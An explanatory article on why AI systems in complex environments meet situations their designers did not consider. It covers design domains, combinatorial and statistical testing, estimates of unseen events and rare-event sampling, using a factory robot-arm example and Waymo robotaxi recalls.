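# AI systems in complex environments: situations unconsidered at design time and robustness to small input changes

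## What does it mean for an AI system to leave its design conditions?

Engineers design an artificial intelligence (AI) system for conditions they can describe, such as the kind of input, the place, the range of lighting or weather, and the way people will use it. Many of these systems then operate in places that nobody can fully describe, such as a public road or a factory floor where people walk about. Such a system eventually encounters a condition its designers did not consider, and its behaviour there is uncertain. Safety engineers count this as a source of risk in its own right. Engineers commonly respond by requiring the system's outputs to stay reliable when its inputs change slightly.

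One example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot arm in a factory moves parts from a belt to a table. A camera hangs above the arm, and software examines each picture and stops the arm when it detects a person nearby. If the software reports a person who isn't there, the arm stops and the factory loses time. If it misses a person, the arm may hit them.

### The argument from complexity

Steimers and Schneider work at a German institute for occupational safety and health. Their 2022 paper, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, catalogues the technical features that can make an AI system dangerous, including the complexity of the task and of the environment.

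According to the paper, people turn to AI when conventional technology offers no alternative, so the task, the surroundings or both tend to be complex. A complex environment has a large state space, the set of all the states it can be in. In the factory hall, a state includes where each person stands, what they wear and carry, how the light falls and what lies on the floor. The hall also changes over the years, and each change adds states. Nobody can analyse all of this completely, so the specification (the document that sets out what the system must do and under which conditions) stays somewhat vague and incomplete. In operation, the actual conditions may then fall outside the specified limits. Complex environments quickly produce situations that nobody considered at design time, and these put reliability and safety at risk. The paper therefore requires an AI system to give reliable results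 even when its input parameters change slightly.

Steimers and Schneider argue that AI systems are deterministic, except for those that keep learning during use, so the same picture always produces the same output. In their argument, the uncertainty arises because people cannot fully describe the task and the surroundings, which makes the systems' behaviour look erratic.

Designers can sometimes shrink the state space by rewording a requirement. The paper's example is also a robot arm. The requirement "The arm must not reach for a human" forces the system to recognise humans, who vary enormously in shape, clothing and posture. "The arm may grip only these workpieces" serves the same purpose, and an engineer can specify a workpiece completely. But an arm that grips only workpieces can still swing into a person standing in its path, so the stopping function in the factory hall has to cope with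 the large state space.

Steimers and Schneider drew their list from the research literature, compared it with existing work on certification and standards, and then checked it against reports of fatal accidents, which led them to add hardware faults. This procedure supports treating complexity as a source of risk, but it does not test the argument's last step, from unconsidered situations to small input changes. The paper gives no experiment or citation for that step.

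The same risk appears in an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), which has an annex of common risk sources. The American National Standards Institute's overview, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists seven of them, including "complexity of environment". The annex is informative, meaning that it offers material to consider and imposes no requirement. Steimers and Schneider checked their own list against the ongoing work of SC 42, the committee that wrote the standard, so the two lists are not independent findings and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

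### A trained model and a written program

A factory could protect its workers from a robot arm without AI, by surrounding the arm with a light barrier that cuts the power when something interrupts the beam. An engineer wrote this rule down, so anyone can read it, compare it with the specification and test it on both sides of its limit. However, the barrier can't distinguish a person from an object, so a box on a trolley will also stop the arm.

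Software that recognises people in pictures usually contains a trained model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The input is the picture as a list of numbers, 921,600 of them for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The output here is a single number between 0 and 1, used as the estimated probability that a person is near the arm. The arm stops when this number exceeds a threshold.

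No engineer sets the parameters by hand. The developers collect training data, in this case thousands of pictures that people have labelled "person" or "no person". They also choose a loss, a formula that turns each error into a number. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th picture, $y_i$ for its label (1 for a person, 0 for none), $\theta$ for the parameters and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the output. A common choice, the cross-entropy loss, is

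$$\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) = \begin{cases} -\ln f_\theta(x_i) & \text{if } y_i = 1 \\ -\ln\,(1 - f_\theta(x_i)) & \text{if } y_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

If a person is in the picture and the output is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the output is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. A training algorithm then changes the parameters in many small steps so as to lower the average over all $n$ pictures:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

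This sum includes only the $n$ collected pictures, so the developers rely on the model to generalise, that is, to give right answers on other pictures that resemble them. They check this with test data, which are labelled pictures they kept out of the training. If the test pictures come from the same hall in the same month as the training pictures, a good result is weak evidence that the model will work in another hall.

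An average can also hide a rare failure. Suppose one training picture in 10,000 contains a crouching worker, and the model gives each of these pictures an output of 0.1. The average loss rises by only about 0.0002, so correcting the fault would barely reduce the loss that training minimises. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, also warns that frequent observations can steer a model away from rarer but real behaviour. It adds that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases.

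In conventional software, developers interpret the specification and write code that implements it. In machine learning, according to Steimers and Schneider, the data have to describe the specification implicitly. If the training images leave out a situation, the system therefore has no examples of it to learn from, even if the written specification covers it.

### The terms

The operating environment is everything outside the system that can affect its inputs or the consequences of its outputs. The lamps and the workers' clothes belong to it because they affect the pictures. The speed of the arm and the grip of the floor never show in the pictures, but they also belong to it because they affect whether a late stop injures someone. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the environment from the task, so a new destination for a self-driving car changes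 the task, while a new building site along the way changes the environment.

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the camera, these might be an indoor setting, lighting between 300 and 1,000 lux, adults in ordinary work clothes who stand, walk or crouch, and one type of arm at one speed. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) use a closely related term, application domain, in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer institutes, a German research organisation. The application domain is the set of inputs that developers expect in operation and intend the system to process correctly. Here, that means the images the camera produces rather than the conditions in the hall. Poretschkin and colleagues concede that nobody ever completes such a description.

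An unconsidered situation is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that the designers neither specified nor tested. It can lie inside or outside the design domain. Some situations outside the domain have been considered, such as outdoor use when the manual forbids it.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended task under stated conditions over time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A system can be reliable but unsafe. Suppose the software commands a robot arm to stop every time a person comes within half a metre, as specified, but the arm needs a full metre to come to rest. The system is perfectly reliable, but it will injure people. A system can also be safe without doing its intended task, as when the arm never moves.

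A perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size by a stated measure. For example, the limit might be that no colour value in a picture changes by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A system is locally robust at an input if its output stays correct, or nearly the same, for every perturbation of that input up to a given size. The limit doesn't measure how large the change in the world is. When a worker puts on a white jacket, the change in the world is trivial, but thousands of pixels change by far more than 2.

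Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Steimers and Schneider describe two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because the seasons alter the light or a technician replaces a sensor with a new variant. Reusing a model in a new setting also changes the inputs, and does so all at once. A system trained to find people in photographs from social networks may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment, because its training data contained none. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. If a factory speeds up a robot arm, a worker two metres away may now be too close. A model that still classifies that distance as safe would then be wrong, even though the image of the worker has not changed.

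### Three cases in the factory hall

Suppose vibration loosens the camera mount and the pictures blur slightly, or the sensor warms up and adds grain. The designers expected some blur and grain, and any human looking at the pictures would still see the worker at once. This is the first case, a small deviation inside the design domain. Poretschkin and colleagues treat it as a matter of robustness and ask developers to list such disturbances, estimate how often and how strongly each occurs, and work out what damage an error could do. Developers then set a performance target for each type of disturbance and test against it. Robustness also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight deviation that produces a gross error. Poretschkin and colleagues regard them as signs of weakness in a model even when there is no attacker.

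The second case is an unconsidered combination of conditions inside the domain. Suppose the light is dim but above 300 lux, a worker in grey overalls is crouching beside the belt, and the arm is holding a large grey panel that hides half of the worker from the camera. The specification allows each of these conditions, and the developers tested each, but never all of them together. The system is still required to answer correctly, and nobody knows whether it will. The Fraunhofer catalogue calls such inputs corner cases, meaning inputs that the system should process correctly but that are so rare a random sample would probably miss them. Its example is a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked car. The catalogue requires developers to document a search for corner cases, but it cannot require them to find them all. For open surroundings, it calls for a strategy, such as logging, to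 account for new scenarios during operation.

In the third case a condition lies outside the domain, for example when a pipe bursts and fills the hall with steam, or when the company moves the arm to an open yard where it rains. Poretschkin and colleagues mention a drone built for open terrain but flown between tall buildings, and a voice assistant whose user speaks an unexpected language. Even a closed setting does not fully prevent this, since a person could end up on a conveyor belt where a machine inspects goods.

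The application boundary separates the first case in the catalogue from the third. It is the level of disturbance up to which the system should process an input correctly. For pedestrian detection, developers might express it as the share of a person's body that other objects hide. Within the boundary, the developers must show that the output is right. Beyond it, they no longer expect a right output, but the system must detect that it cannot handle the input so that some other response can take over. The change is often gradual, since a little noise is normal and a lot of noise makes any camera unusable. The position of the boundary therefore depends partly on how much risk the developers will accept.

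The second case fits this scheme less well. It lies within the boundary, so the duty to be correct applies. But if developers set the boundary for one disturbance at a time, such as a maximum level of noise or concealment, they can't tell from it which combinations they have failed to try. The picture of the crouching worker also need not be a slight variation on any picture in the training data, since it may differ from all of them in most of its pixels.

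These differences are easy to overlook because some documents define "robustness" more broadly than others. Jensen and colleagues call a self-driving car robust if it keeps working in conditions nobody foresaw during design and training. Steimers and Schneider define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances of use, which would include the crouching worker and, if the arm is still running, the steam. The robustness risk area in the Fraunhofer catalogue covers minor changes within the boundary. A test with slightly blurred pictures provides evidence of robustness in this last sense.

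Steimers and Schneider argue that because complex environments produce situations nobody considered, like the half-hidden worker or the burst pipe, a system's outputs must stay reliable when its inputs change slightly, as in the blurred picture. This requirement is narrower than the problem. It leaves open whether a system that gives steady answers on pictures close to the ones its designers had is any more trustworthy when the next picture is not close to any of them.

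## Why can designers neither list nor test every situation?

The obvious remedy for the crouching worker behind the grey panel is to write down every situation the factory hall can produce and test the software on each one. The list grows too fast for this. Suppose a scene has 20 factors, such as the light level, the worker's posture, the colour of the overalls and the size of the part in the gripper, and suppose each factor takes only five values. The number of different scenes is then

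$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. Bryce, Lei and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing*, use the same numbers to show why software testers can't try everything. At one scene per second the full set would take about three million years, and a twenty-first factor would make it fifteen million.

Small combinations are far less numerous. There are 190 ways to choose two factors out of 20, and two factors with five values each have 25 pairs of values. The totals for pairs and for triples are

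$$\binom{20}{2} \times 5^2 = 4{,}750 \qquad\qquad \binom{20}{3} \times 5^3 = 142{,}500$$

Each scene also contains 190 of these pairs, one for every choice of two factors. That is why as few as 45 scenes can include all 4,750 pairs, as Bryce and colleagues report.

### Testing combinations of a few factors

In combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, engineers pick a number $t$ and build a covering array, a test set where every combination of values of any $t$ factors occurs at least once. The evidence for this method comes from software failures that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures, larger combinations caused progressively fewer, and hardly any failure involved more than six. For example, a typical two-factor fault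 appears only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. If every failure involves at most $t$ factors, testing all t-way combinations is roughly as good as exhaustive testing. NIST adds that this still doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

A small case from the factory shows what the method does and what it can miss. Take three factors with two values each, which makes eight possible scenes. These four contain every pair:

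| Test | Light | Worker | Panel in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | standing | no |
| 2 | bright | crouching | yes |
| 3 | dim | standing | yes |
| 4 | dim | crouching | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of values, but no test covers the dim scene with a crouching worker and a panel. Software that fails only in that scene passes all four tests, and its developers can truthfully report complete 2-way coverage.

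Developers can also measure the coverage of their existing tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a data set. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as a crouching worker in an empty hall. Measuring only pairs can make testing look nearly complete when many larger combinations are missing. In the example with 20 factors, 100 scenes drawn at random would contain about 98% of the pairs, 55% of the triples and 15% of the four-way combinations, if all values are equally likely.

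For self-driving cars, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends measuring how many combinations of factors the tests cover, because the usual measures don't apply. Aviation engineers, for instance, check that tests exercise every decision in the code, but a neural network has no such decisions. NIST suggests covering all 5-way to 7-way combinations. If each factor has five values, that takes at least 3,125 scenes for 5-way coverage and 78,125 for 7-way. The paper mentions a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A 4-way test set over those factors would have included that scene, but designers might not have thought to list the truck's angle before the crash.

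The six-factor pattern may not hold for trained models. NIST found it in software that people wrote, where a branch in the code typically checks a few conditions. The model in the factory combines 921,600 numbers at once, and its errors may not depend on just a few nameable factors. *TestifAI (2026)*, a paper on testing deep learning systems, notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, cite studies in which 2-way to 4-way combinations exposed over 90% of software failures. They think the method suits object detection too, since a network may be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties, but they add random sampling to catch what a covering array misses. The most direct evidence is a 2023 comparison by Klück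 and colleagues, which NIST quotes. In their driving experiments, 3-way testing found every type of fault on their list, while random testing and search-based testing did not always do so. This is encouraging, but such a list can only include faults that somebody has already identified.

The way testers describe a scene leaves two further gaps. First, they have to reduce continuous factors to a handful of values, so the range from 300 to 1,000 lux might become 300, 475, 650, 825 and 1,000. The tests then miss a fault that occurs only at 400 lux, where the lamps happen to flicker. Second, a description such as "dim, crouching, panel" fits an endless number of different pictures. In a hand-written program, one example can often represent the rest because the same lines of code handle them all, but a trained model can get one of these pictures right and the next one wrong.

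Testing with a covering array also can't show how often a system will fail in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) demonstrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and in that proportion the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but their samples didn't match the proportions the system would meet in use. The problem is worse with a covering array, because a one-in-a-million combination can count as much as an everyday one.

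Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the description of the design domain and drawing test cases from it in realistic proportions. The results can then be used to estimate a failure rate. But rare scenes become rare in the test set again, so a team that also wants to search for odd combinations needs both kinds of test. Like the covering array, his method can draw only on what the description contains.

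### Situations missing from the list

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise even though no component is broken, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It sorts the scenarios a system may meet into four areas, which the factory can illustrate:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a worker stands in good light and the arm stops | Area 4: a new reflection on the floor leaves the output unchanged |
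| Hazardous | Area 2: low sun through a window blinds the camera | Area 3: the panel hides a crouching worker and the arm keeps moving |

Developers shrink area 2 (known hazards) by changing the design or restricting its use. They shrink area 3 (unknown hazards) by searching for hazards, since each one they find moves to area 2, where they can deal with it. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because nobody can show that area 3 is empty.

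T-way testing can find hazards in area 3 that are untried combinations of factors already on the list. If "steam" is not on the list, no value of $t$ will produce the burst pipe. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "open context" for surroundings in which engineers cannot define the desired behaviour for every possible set of conditions. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that a classifier that sorts objects into $n$ categories will at some point see an object that fits none of them. It must give a wrong answer unless its designers included "none of the above" and gave it a way to recognise that case.

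Since the hall keeps changing, even a complete list would go out of date. A safety argument based on a description of the surroundings therefore needs to state the period for which it holds, as Kroll and Berzins suggest.

People and other machines also react to the system, which creates situations that didn't exist before it arrived. Workers who learn that the arm always stops for them may start walking much closer to it. Rueß and Burton point out that an automated car on the road has to deal with human drivers and with automated cars from other manufacturers that follow different norms, and that together they form a larger system that no single manufacturer controls. A designer can list what another car might do on its own, but how that car responds to the designer's car depends partly on how the designer's car drives.

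People's reactions to a system can shape the data used to build its next version. Kroll and Berzins describe a system that recommends steps for diagnosing engine faults. Technicians follow the recommendations and repair the engine, so in the records these steps come before a successful repair, and the next version recommends them more strongly. A quicker procedure never appears in the records because nobody tries it, so collecting more records of this kind wouldn't help to find it.

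### Training data as the specification

Engineers verify conventional software by comparing its behaviour with a specification, and they separately validate the specification by asking whether it captures what people want. Kroll and Berzins point out that when training data replaces the specification, it is unclear what to verify the model against. A labelled test set partly solves this problem, but it is another finite collection of examples.

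Suppose every person in the training pictures wears a yellow vest, and no picture without a person contains one. A model that detects people and a model that detects yellow vests can then have the same loss, so the data don't show which of the two the developers wanted. The models give different outputs when a visitor walks in without a vest. By then the developers may already have excellent test results, because the test pictures came from the same hall with the same dress code. A written specification to "detect people" would clearly include the visitor, but the training algorithm doesn't use that specification.

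The people who label the pictures also have to make decisions, such as whether a hand at the edge of the frame or a reflection in a steel door counts as a person. If they decide differently, the model learns from both decisions, and the disagreement may not appear in any document. A programmer who had to write a rule for hands would at least have noticed that there was a decision to make.

Developers who reuse a trained model in effect accept someone else's specification without examining it. The model from social networks, whose training data included no protective equipment, would also need higher precision in a factory, as Steimers and Schneider point out. Missing one face in fifty is a nuisance in a photo service, but the same miss rate would be intolerable in a function that stops a robot arm.

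### How many trials show that failures are rare?

Instead of listing situations, developers could run the system for a long time in the place where it will work. The system would then encounter situations as often as they naturally occur, including ones nobody had thought of. Developers can use statistics to calculate precisely how long this takes.

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, such a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that $p$ is small. By convention, statisticians rule out every $p$ for which the run would have had a probability below 5%. The limit lies where

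$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. A thousand clean trials show that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand, and nothing better than that.

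Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so $p$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. Dividing three by $p$ gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

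Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 without a fatal crash. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that they would kill fewer than about 230 people per 100 million miles, which is about 200 times the human rate. Safety is easier to demonstrate for injuries because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

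A test without fatal crashes is the most favourable case. Real fleets will have some, and the fatality rate must then be estimated from the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that knowing the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human fatality rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars need an even longer test because deaths are rarer. Robotaxi companies have since put much larger fleets on the road, which shortens the test, but driving those miles exposes passengers and other road users to situations the fleet hasn't yet encountered.

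The RAND calculation also assumes that the car, its surroundings and the pattern of driving stay constant. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who makes this point and says the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. A developer who updates the software every few weeks, or opens a service in a city with snow, can't simply add the new miles to the old ones. Some of the earlier evidence surely still counts, but the formula doesn't show how much.

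In the early 1990s two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made the same case about programs written by people in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For functions such as flight control, authorities may want a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in about $10^{10}$ hours, so testing a single copy of the system would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

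One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one set of data, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but testing would take around 340,000 years to reveal the last bug alone. Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and multiply their small failure probabilities. That works only if the programs fail independently, and experiments can't establish independence at such low rates. The assumption looks even weaker for trained models, since two models trained on the same pictures have both missed the same crouching workers.

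### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Designers can use a log of past events to estimate how much is still missing, but not to identify what is missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a team sorts every event in its log into types, such as "worker crosses with trolley" or "bird in the hall", and type $k$ has the probability $p_k$. After $n$ independent events, the team has not yet seen type $k$ with probability $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected share of future events that belong to unseen types is therefore

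$$U_n = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

The team knows none of these probabilities. But consider how many types it expects to see exactly once in $n+1$ events. For type $k$ there are $n+1$ positions where the single occurrence could fall, so the expected number is

$$\sum_k (n+1)\, p_k (1-p_k)^n = (n+1)\, U_n$$

The two sums are the same apart from the factor $n+1$. The number of types seen exactly once, $N_1$, divided by the number of events is thus a good estimate of the unseen share:

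$$U_n \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 500 of 100,000 logged events belong to types that occurred only once, about 0.5% of future events will be of types missing from the log. In a hall with 1,000 events a day, that is about five a day.

The estimate holds only for events from the same conditions as the log, so it does not apply to a move to the open yard. It also depends on how finely the team divides its event types, because a team that uses only "person" and "no person" will soon have no singletons left. It counts only logged events, and the system may not have recorded something it failed to detect. Most of the unseen events are probably harmless and belong in area 4 of the ISO scheme. Still, the estimate is easy to compute, and if it is far from zero, the team has little basis for calling its list complete.

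How fast the unseen share shrinks depends on how the frequencies fall off. Suppose that the most common type has the probability $c$, the second $c/4$, the third $c/9$ and so on, so that $p_k = c/k^2$ with $c = 6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$. For large $n$ an integral approximates the sum:

$$U_n \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{c}{x^2}\, e^{-nc/x^2}\, dx = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi c}{n}} \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

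The unseen share is about 0.7% after 10,000 events and about 0.07% after a million, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as much data. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as $1/k^{1.5}$, the same cut takes a thousand times as much. Real environments need not follow either formula, but a team can track how its own share of singletons declines as the log grows.

Developers of self-driving cars commonly drive until something unexpected happens, fix the problem and drive on. *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), by Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this works well only if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble. If a car meets one surprise per 1,000 miles and there are only ten kinds, all equally common, the developers will almost certainly have met all ten after 100,000 miles. If there are 100,000 equally common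 kinds, they will have met about 100 surprises over the same distance, nearly all of them different. Fixing every one would reduce the rate of surprises by only about 0.1%, too little for passengers to notice.

Both roads look alike at first, because the developers see one surprise per 1,000 miles on each. They can tell the roads apart by checking the log for repeats. If the same surprises keep recurring, more driving will probably help. If almost every one is new, the developers need another plan, such as building a system that can handle surprises it hasn't met before.

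### Making rare events less rare

Testers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a hidden, crouching worker appears in one scene out of 100,000, and the software misses one in ten of these workers. It then fails once in a million scenes, so random testing would need 100 million scenes to produce about 100 failures. A tester who stages the situation needs only 1,000 scenes, which is 100,000 times fewer, and can multiply the failure rate of 0.1 by the situation's frequency of 1/100,000 to recover the rate of one in a million.

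The general form is importance sampling. If scene $x$ occurs in reality with probability $p(x)$, and the tester draws $m$ scenes from a different distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, the estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in scene $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction corrects for the oversampling.

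Feng and colleagues applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to account for how rarely vehicles make such moves in ordinary traffic. In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng explain that this is needed because dangerous events are so rare that nearly all driving data contain no information about them, which makes it hard to train or test a model for such events.

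This method is a good reply to Kalra and Paddock, who themselves concluded that developers would need methods beyond test-driving. It solves the problem of testing rare situations, but not the problem of listing every situation. The formula requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever the system can fail. A scene that nobody put into the test generator has a $q$ of zero and never appears, so the estimate leaves out its failures, and the tester can't detect the omission from the result. The tester also needs a realistic value for $p(x)$. If hidden workers are ten times as common as the tester believes, their true contribution to the failure rate is ten times the estimate.

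Butler and Finelli considered a simpler kind of acceleration, in which testers feed inputs to the software faster than they would arrive in use. They found it promising only for slow systems. A flight controller already takes ten or more inputs per second, and checking whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. A simulator can check the answer at once because it placed the worker in the scene.

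A programmed simulator contains only what programmers have put into it. Steam, for example, appears only if a programmer added it, and it scatters light in the way the programmer chose. Generated scenes loosen this restriction. In 2026 Waymo, which operates robotaxis, presented a world model, a generative model that produces artificial driving scenes, including ones its cars have never recorded. Such a model can combine things it has learned from many sources, so it can put a rare object on an ordinary street without anyone building it by hand. This helps developers find untried combinations.

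The generator's material comes from its training data and from the people who decide what to request, so a hazard absent from both will turn up only by luck. The generated picture may also be wrong in some detail that matters to a sensor, in which case the test measures how the car behaves in unrealistic conditions. A team could also run a simulator for a billion miles and find almost no types of situation that appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate would then be correct for the simulator, but the team could infer little from it about the road.

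### Restating the task

Designers can narrow a system's task so that they have fewer cases to list. For example, Steimers and Schneider replace the rule "must not reach for a human" with "may grip only these workpieces". A factory that handles twelve parts can record the shape, size and weight of each.

The restated rule has a shorter list, but as Kroll and Berzins' extra category shows, it works only if the system reliably rejects everything not on that list, and the range of things to reject is as large as before. If the arm uses a classifier trained on twelve workpieces, a hand in a grey glove is a thirteenth kind of object, and the classifier may well label it as the part it most resembles. An engineer can avoid this problem by changing the hall as well as the wording, for example by delivering the parts through a chute too narrow for a hand, so that the classifier never has to recognise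 one.

Kroll and Berzins make a similar distinction between closed and open worlds. Checking whether a visitor is one of the known people allowed to enter a building is a bounded task, while identifying any face in the world is an open one. A designer who chooses the bounded task gives up some usefulness in exchange for far fewer possible answers. Steimers and Schneider go further and want developers to examine whether a safety-related function needs machine learning at all. If a light barrier can do the job, for example, designers don't have to list what a person might wear.

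Not every task allows this. A robotaxi company can choose its streets, and withdraw from some of them after trouble, but it can't choose who steps into the road. When designers can't restrict the inputs, they can sometimes limit the outputs instead, so that any behaviour within the limit is safe, however the model arrived at it. An arm that moves slowly and with little force might touch a worker it failed to detect without hurting anyone. Kroll and Berzins regard such limits as one of the stronger forms of argument, but warn that the assumptions behind them can change. The slow arm is harmless while it carries cardboard, but if the factory later uses it to move sheets of glass, it could injure the worker even at the same speed.

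## What has happened when deployed systems met unforeseen conditions?

The best public evidence of how AI systems fail in unforeseen conditions comes from robotaxis. US manufacturers must report every safety recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Alphabet's Waymo announced six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Waymo owns its whole fleet and usually fixes the defect with a software update rather than in a workshop, sometimes months before it files the report.

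The first four rows of the table come from Waymo's filings, and the last two from press accounts of the filings of November 2026.

| Recall and date of events | Condition | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-034, December 2022 to December 2024 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Hit them 16 times | 1,212 | Software, on all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| 25E084, September to November 2025 | School bus with red lights flashing or stop arm out | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | 3,067 | Software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
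| 26E026, 20 April 2026 | Flooded lane on a 40 mph road | Detected the water, slowed and kept going | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and in what weather the cars drive |
| 26E035, 11 April to 18 May 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Entered them 13 times | 3,871 | Software, on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| 26E087, 8 May 2026 | Police officer directing traffic by hand | Stopped as told, then moved off after losing sight of the officer | 4,488 | Software, on all cars by 6 November 2026 |
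| 26E086, 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered or drove in them in 11 incidents | 4,488 | No final remedy yet; Waymo has stopped freeway service |

These diagnoses are Waymo's own. In all four filings, the company left the cause field empty or marked it as not reported, and put any explanation elsewhere in the form.

### When the software recognised the condition

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers have to wait. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described what amounts to a conflict between two rules. One keeps the car stationary while the bus is loading, and the other moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. Both rules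 were already in the software when a release of 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it was waiting for, so the car drove on to clear the way. The remedy ranks staying stopped above clearing the way.

A new element in the software, not on the street, made the car handle an everyday encounter differently than it had with the earlier version of the software. Making the detector robust to slight blurring of the image wouldn't have helped, because the car had already detected the bus.

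The rule conflict was probably not the only cause. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) adds six in Atlanta since May, three months before the faulty release. Not every violation leads to a citation, so these counts don't have to match. But Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had occurred before.

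The violations continued after the update. Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, two months after Waymo finished installing the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

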